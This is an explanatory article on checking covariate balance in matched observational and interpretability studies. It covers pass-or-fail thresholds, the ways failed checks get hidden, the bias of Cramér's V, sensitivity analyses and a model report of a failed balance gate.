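Some medical research groups pass or fail an analysis on a single cut-off. In *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, an analysis fails if any variable has an absolute standardised difference of 0.1 or more after matching. *Risk of aortic aneurysm or dissection following use of fluoroquinolones*, a study of antibiotics, combines three checks defined in advance. The standardised difference must be below 0.1 on every listed variable. To show that the groups overlap, more than 20% of patients in each group must have a middling score for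 how likely they were to receive one drug over the other. The last check uses negative control outcomes, which the drug should not affect, so any apparent effect on them is an error. The estimated average size of these errors must be below 0.25.

Interpretability studies could use negative controls more often. For example, an uncertainty score taken from one model's internals cannot influence whether a separately run model answers the same question correctly. If the second model is also less accurate on the high-uncertainty questions after matching, those questions are probably still harder than the low-uncertainty ones.

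The main argument for a mandatory threshold is that researchers left to choose often check balance badly or not at all. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 papers in leading medical journals. About a fifth reported no diagnostic, and the rest most often used hypothesis tests, despite widespread advice against them. A fixed rule also prevents researchers from explaining away an imbalance after seeing an attractive result.

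A single cut-off passes a standardised difference of 0.099 and fails one of 0.101, although both leave practically the same bias. It also makes a study more likely to pass if researchers check fewer variables. With 500 randomly assigned prompts per group, the chance that at least one variable exceeds 0.10 is 70% if they check ten variables and 30% if they check three.

*Testing Biased Randomization Assumptions and Quantifying Imperfect Matching and Residual Confounding* (Chen, Heng and colleagues, 2021) develops a graded alternative to strict tests for matched pairs and gives an example of why a strict test can be unhelpful. In one dataset, a sensitive test showed that the nuisance variables still predicted which member of each pair received the treatment, yet no single variable differed significantly between the groups, even at the 10% level. Most researchers would not repeat the matching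 in such a case, and might stop reporting the test instead.

Chen, Heng and colleagues measure how far the pairs are from random assignment, under which each member of a pair would be equally likely to be the high unit. They allow the odds to be as uneven as Γ to 1, where Γ = 1 is random assignment. To estimate Γ, they train a classifier on half of the pairs to identify the high unit from the nuisance variables, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves. The smallest Γ compatible with the classifier's success is the residual sensitivity value. They then allow for odds that uneven when they analyse the outcome.

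Suppose a study has 800 matched pairs, and the classifier correctly identifies the high prompt in 240 of the 400 pairs in each half. Random assignment would give about 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so assignment within the pairs is clearly not random. The smallest Γ that the test does not reject at the 5% level is about 1.23, which corresponds to a probability of 55% instead of 50%. If the high prompt has the better outcome in 58% of the pairs, that is 4.5 standard errors above 50% but only about 1.6 above 55%, and the one-sided p-value rises from a few in a million to about 0.05. Allowing for the remaining imbalance therefore turns strong evidence into borderline evidence, which a pass-or-fail verdict would not show. The method assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders.

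The proposed gate rejects a study only at the outer limits, where regression becomes unreliable or too few units remain. In the marginal band, researchers must adjust for a chance imbalance but don't lose the study, so they have less reason to shorten the list of variables. Those who work with matched pairs can also report the residual sensitivity value. Everyone can report the expected leftover bias beside the outcome gap, so that a reader who disagrees with a limit of 25% can apply a different one.

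## Reporting a balance check that failed

A study that fails its balance gate is still worth publishing if readers can see which variable failed, by how much, and what the researcher did next. Most of what they need costs little to provide, because the researcher has already calculated it:

- every nuisance variable on the original list, including any that the researcher later dropped, and why
- the balance on each variable before and after matching, with the raw means or proportions and the standard deviation in the denominator
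- the number of units in each group before and after, and how the dropped units differ from the rest
- the limit for each variable, the date the researcher set it, and whether anyone had seen the outcomes by then
- every matching attempt, with its balance, its retention and its outcome gap
- which units each estimate uses.

The researcher should calculate the outcome gaps for abandoned attempts only after choosing the final matching.

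Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, come close to this standard. They compared old and new versions of language models that score research proposals, and one table lists every test they ran, including the failures, with its result and when they fixed its design. They also state that they set the thresholds of a proposed audit only after some of the data existed, so readers know to treat those thresholds with caution. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, also report an unfavourable check. They studied whether people post less after the social network X displays a correction on one of their posts, compared with people whose matched posts had no displayed correction. In one version of the analysis, the two groups' posting trends already differed significantly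 in one of the three weeks tested before the correction (p = 0.047). They also report a joint test of all three weeks, which found no significant difference (p = 0.154).

### How failures get hidden

An average over many variables can hide a large imbalance in a few. *Secondhand Stress* (2026), a study of online communities for graduate admissions, checked 518 variables. Before adjustment, the mean absolute standardised difference was 0.026, but the largest was 0.413 and seven exceeded 0.15. Adjustment reduced the largest to 0.128 and the mean only to 0.022. The study reports all of these figures, whereas the mean alone would have made the data look well balanced even before adjustment.

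*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which uses language models to annotate texts, reports that weighting reduced its mean difference from 0.18 to 0.06 but left 12 of 843 variables above 0.2. Excluding those 12 variables from the analysis gave similar results, but this is weak reassurance because leaving a variable out does not make the groups more alike on it. It also matters more which variables failed than how many.

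A researcher can also remove the worst-balanced variable from the list. Readers will notice only if the original list is public, or if the paper discusses a variable that is missing from its balance table.

Moving the limit is even easier, because researchers can cite precedents for both 0.10 and 0.25. A difference of 0.18 fails under the first limit but is acceptable under the second. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, notes under its balance table that differences below 0.10 are excellent and those below 0.25 are acceptable. Three of its 20 differences exceed 0.10, and the largest is 0.153, for articles on history and society. Nothing suggests that the limit was moved, but readers need to know which limit was set in advance to tell whether the groups passed.

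Finally, a balance table may cover only the variables that the researcher matched on. Good balance on those variables shows mainly that the matching algorithm worked. *LOCKR* (2026) studies the hidden states of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps. It matched examples with a correct early answer to examples with a wrong one on 18 surface features, and helpfully reports the worst imbalance among them, which never exceeded 0.085 in six benchmark pools. It also warns that the groups may differ in other observable ways, which only a check on unmatched variables would reveal.

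### The Interchange-Sobol study

Guo, Du and Chen (2026) ran a check of that kind in *Beyond Importance*, and it failed. Their study is an intervention study, so it has no high and low groups, but it does match prompts. For a prompt such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", they replaced the output of one component of the language model GPT-2 small with its output on another prompt, the donor. They measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A component's score is the average squared change divided by twice the variance of that preference.

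Across 500 pairs of prompts, the first feed-forward layer scored 0.181, the highest of 24 components. It ranked between 9th and 13th on three standard measures of importance. Guo and colleagues conclude that this layer carries information about the answer that the standard measures underestimate.

They chose each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in the strength of the model's preference and in each layer's direct contribution to it. They matched prompts this way to keep the swapped activations realistic, not to balance the prompts' content, so they checked three variables that the matching had ignored. Relation type is the kind of fact a prompt asks for, such as ownership or citizenship.

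| Variable | Statistic | Matched donors | Random donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation type | Cramér's V | 0.229 | 0.173 |
| Answer category | Cramér's V | 0.091 | 0.040 |
| Prompt length | Standardised difference | 0.041 | −0.033 |

Relation type failed the balance check, which set a limit of 0.10 for both statistics. Guo and colleagues then ran two further analyses. In the first, they reweighted the pairs as if donors had been chosen independently of relation type. The feed-forward layer's score rose slightly, to 0.197 (95% interval 0.137 to 0.242), and the next-highest component scored 0.045. The five highest-ranked components were the same under three ways of limiting extreme weights.

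The second analysis gave separate scores for the 22 relations with at least ten original prompts. The weighted average for the feed-forward layer was 0.176, close to the original 0.181, but one relation scored 0.93 and half of the 22 scored 0.10 or less. This analysis does not remove the imbalance, because it groups pairs by the original prompt's relation and leaves the donors unchanged, but it shows that the overall score describes some kinds of fact much better than others.

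The most convincing evidence comes from a rerun that varied the donors. The feed-forward layer scored 0.170 with the published donors and 0.167 with random ones, and its score was at least 2.5 times the main runner-up's under every donor rule tested. This comparison covers only two components, but together with the reweighting it makes relation imbalance an unlikely explanation for the layer ranking first.

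### Could the study have met its limit?

Cramér's V can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. When two lists of labels come from the same population, the chi-squared statistic averages about K − 1, where K is the number of categories. Since V is √(χ²/n), its typical chance value is about

√((K − 1)/n)

Here n is 1,000, because the table contains 500 original prompts and 500 donors. The paper does not state K, but its figures imply 34 relations. A V of 0.229 gives a χ² of 1,000 × 0.229², or 52.4, which matches the reported p-value of 0.018 if K is 34. The chance level is then √(33/1,000), or 0.18, close to the 0.173 that random donors produced. Even with 22 relations, the minimum that the stratified analysis allows, the chance level would be 0.14.

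Random donors therefore had almost no prospect of meeting the limit. With 34 relations, V would fall below 0.10 less than once in 20,000 attempts. Passing 95% of the time would take about 2,400 pairs instead of 500. Answer category has only five values, so its chance level is 0.06 and the same limit is within reach. (These figures treat both lists as random draws. If each of the 500 prompts served exactly once as an original, only the donors would vary, and the chance level for relation type would be about 0.13.)

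Using each prompt once as an original and once as a donor would have met the limit, because the two lists would then have been identical and V would have been zero.

Noise does not fully explain the failure, however. Bergsma's *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s* proposes a correction for this bias and shows by simulation that it helps most with large tables and small samples. For a table comparing two groups, the correction subtracts (K − 1)/(n − 1) from V², sets negative results to zero and takes the square root. The corrected values are 0 for the random donors and 0.14 for the matched ones, so the matched donors still fail. A limit on the corrected statistic would have been fairer than a limit of 0.10 on the raw one.

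V also does not measure the problem that Guo and colleagues describe. They say the imbalance arises because matching slightly over-represents pairs with the same relation, but V compares the overall mix of relations in the two lists, so it would be zero even if every donor shared its original's relation. Same-relation pairs matter because they lower the score. In a separate experiment, the feed-forward layer scored 0.081 when donors shared the relation and 0.214 when they shared neither subject nor relation. Comparing the share of same-relation pairs under matched and random donors would have measured the over-representation directly.

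### Declining a causal reading, or adjusting

Zhang and Yang disclose a larger imbalance and do less to correct it, but they also make a weaker claim. They tested whether judge models treat proposals they have seen before differently. The new version of the Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, and this gap was 0.155 standard deviations larger for proposals that the model could identify by title. Those proposals were also older and had higher scores from human reviewers, with standardised differences of 0.49 to 0.73 across two judge models. Zhang and Yang call the larger gap their weakest finding and warn against interpreting the comparison causally.

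Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how much the imbalance might matter. The new Qwen version was more lenient by 0.23 standard deviations on the lowest-rated third of proposals and by 0.41 on the highest-rated third. If ratings are roughly normal, the difference in leniency grows by about 0.08 for each standard deviation of rating, so an imbalance of 0.73 would produce a gap of about 0.06. Rating alone could explain over a third of the 0.155 gap. The proposals' age might explain more or less than that. Readers would have learned more from this rough calculation than from the warning alone.

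In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) asked whether users respond with more curiosity after a chatbot asks an exploratory question than after a routine one. They matched the two kinds of question on seven features of the conversation, within the same model family and topic. Across four datasets, 20 of the 28 standardised differences still exceeded 0.10 after matching, and nine exceeded 0.25. They adjusted for this imbalance.

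The length of the chatbot's response was the worst-balanced variable. Responses with exploratory questions were longer by 0.81, 0.72 and 0.64 standard deviations in three datasets, and the difference was −0.02 in the fourth, LMSYS. Yet the difference for all the data combined is −0.008. It can be this low only if the LMSYS difference, measured in words, is negative and large enough to cancel the other three. For such a difference to equal only −0.02 standard deviations, LMSYS response lengths must vary enormously, perhaps because of a few extremely long responses. Such a large standard deviation could also hide an imbalance within LMSYS. Readers can see the problem because the table reports each dataset as well as the combined figure.

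Borah and colleagues included the same seven variables in a regression and described the results as adjusted associations. Regression adjustment is reasonable for small imbalances, but differences of 0.6 to 0.8 are well beyond the range in which Rubin considered it reliable. The regression also leaves out one of their main outcomes, the share of users whom a language model judged to be curious. That share was 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points higher after exploratory questions in three of the datasets, but these figures come directly from the unbalanced matched pairs.

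Calling a result an association discourages readers from inferring a cause, but doesn't tell them whether response length explains the association. The paper also describes the regression sample as the matched pairs in the main text but as all eligible questions in an appendix, so readers can't tell which sample the adjustment used.

### Options after a failure

If nobody has seen the outcomes, the researcher can rematch. The original claim can then stand in full, provided that the new groups pass and the report includes the failed attempt. *Counterfactual Gate-Support Decomposition* (2026), a study of filters for training data, forbids any change to its matching rules after a failure. That suits a study that reports whether matching is feasible under fixed rules as a finding, but most comparisons don't need this restriction. Guo and colleagues suggest adding relation type to the features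 used for choosing donors, though this may make the activations less realistic.

Dropping units with a propensity score near 0 or 1 (trimming) can make a claim about the remaining units defensible. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* kept only observations with scores between 0.05 and 0.95, which excluded 30% of its data. Because trimming can remove this much, the researcher must describe the excluded units as well as check balance again.

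Regression can rescue a claim about the adjusted gap when the imbalance is moderate. Reweighting can do the same without modelling the outcome, by giving more weight to units that are under-represented in their group. But a few units may then dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the main reweighted analysis by Guo and colleagues, the effective sample size was 376 of 500 pairs, a modest loss. Reweighting also can't supply combinations missing from the sample. The 34 relations allow 1,156 combinations of original and donor relation, so 500 pairs must leave more than half of them empty. A report should include both the effective sample size and the balance after weighting.

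Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result. The usual method for matched pairs is Rosenbaum bounds, which use the same Γ as the residual sensitivity value: the most uneven odds that one member of a pair, and not the other, is the high unit. Suppose a study has 120 pairs in which the model answers exactly one of the two prompts correctly, and in 78 of them it is the low prompt. If either member was equally likely to be the high unit, we would expect 60, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.0005. If the odds could be as uneven as Γ to 1, the expected number could be as high as 120 × Γ/(1 + Γ), and the p-value reaches 0.05 when Γ is about 1.36. A confounder that almost determined which answer was correct, and that made the odds 1.36 to 1, could therefore explain the result.

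The E-value, which VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, works with risk ratios and does not require pairs. Suppose the model gets 30% of the high group and 20% of the low group wrong, a risk ratio (RR) of 1.5. Then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37

To explain the whole difference, an unmeasured confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 2.37 with both group membership and wrong answers, after adjustment for the measured variables. A weaker association with one would be enough if the association with the other were stronger. With 500 prompts per group, the lower end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio is 1.20, which has an E-value of 1.70.

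Whether an E-value of 2.37 is reassuring depends on how strong the known nuisance variables are. A confounder with a risk ratio of a for group membership and b for the outcome can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of ab/(a + b − 1). Suppose long prompts are 1.8 times as common in the high group and 1.6 times as likely to get a wrong answer. The factor is 2.88/2.4 = 1.2, so adjusting for an unmeasured variable as strong as length could lower the risk ratio from 1.5 to no less than 1.25 and could not eliminate the association.

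Neither method corrects a failed balance check on a measured variable. Both assume that the estimate already accounts for the measured variables, so reporting a large E-value beside an unadjusted imbalance in length is misleading. They are useful after rematching or adjustment has succeeded.

If none of these steps is enough, the researcher can narrow the claim. If only one source dataset is unbalanced, the researcher can reanalyse the others and, if they pass the balance check, limit the claim to them. The researcher can also report the raw difference without suggesting that it exceeds what the nuisance variables explain. If the expected leftover bias is about as large as the observed gap, or if the nuisance variable coincides with the label, as in the study of reasoning types by Sahoo and colleagues, the researcher should withdraw the claim and collect new data.

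### A failed gate, written up

In this hypothetical study, a researcher tests whether a model is less accurate on prompts with a high uncertainty-probe score, after accounting for the nuisance variables. The researcher estimates each prompt's difficulty twice, using two separate sets of other models, and matches prompts on the first estimate only.

| Nuisance variable | Matched on? | Standardised difference before | After | Fails above | Spurious gap in accuracy (points) | Verdict |
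|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log prompt length | Yes | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Source dataset (combined) | Yes, exactly | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.0 | Pass |
| Mean word frequency | Yes | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.1 | Pass |
| Difficulty, first estimate | Yes | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.25 | counted below | Pass |
| Difficulty, second estimate | No | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 3.8 | Fail |
| Activation norm | No | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.1 | Pass |
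| Total | | | | 2.5 points | 4.5 | Fail |

A report of this result could read as follows:

> The matched groups failed our balance check. We fixed the variables and limits before grading any answers, and we divided all differences by the pooled standard deviation from before matching. Matching kept 1,020 of the 1,500 prompts in each group (68%); the high-scoring prompts that we dropped were longer and harder than those we kept. The matched groups still differed by 0.27 standard deviations on a difficulty estimate that we had not used for matching. We tried calipers of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 and chose 0.10 before grading. They left differences in difficulty of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.27, and accuracy gaps of 7.9, 7.0 and 6.8 points. With the chosen caliper, accuracy was 7.0 points lower in the high-scoring group (95% interval 3.0 to 11.0), but we expect the remaining imbalances to produce about 4.5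 points of this gap. Regression would not fully correct for the imbalances, because both estimates of difficulty are noisy. We therefore report only that the model was less accurate on prompts with high probe scores, not that the score predicts accuracy beyond difficulty. We are collecting new prompts with more reliable difficulty ratings.
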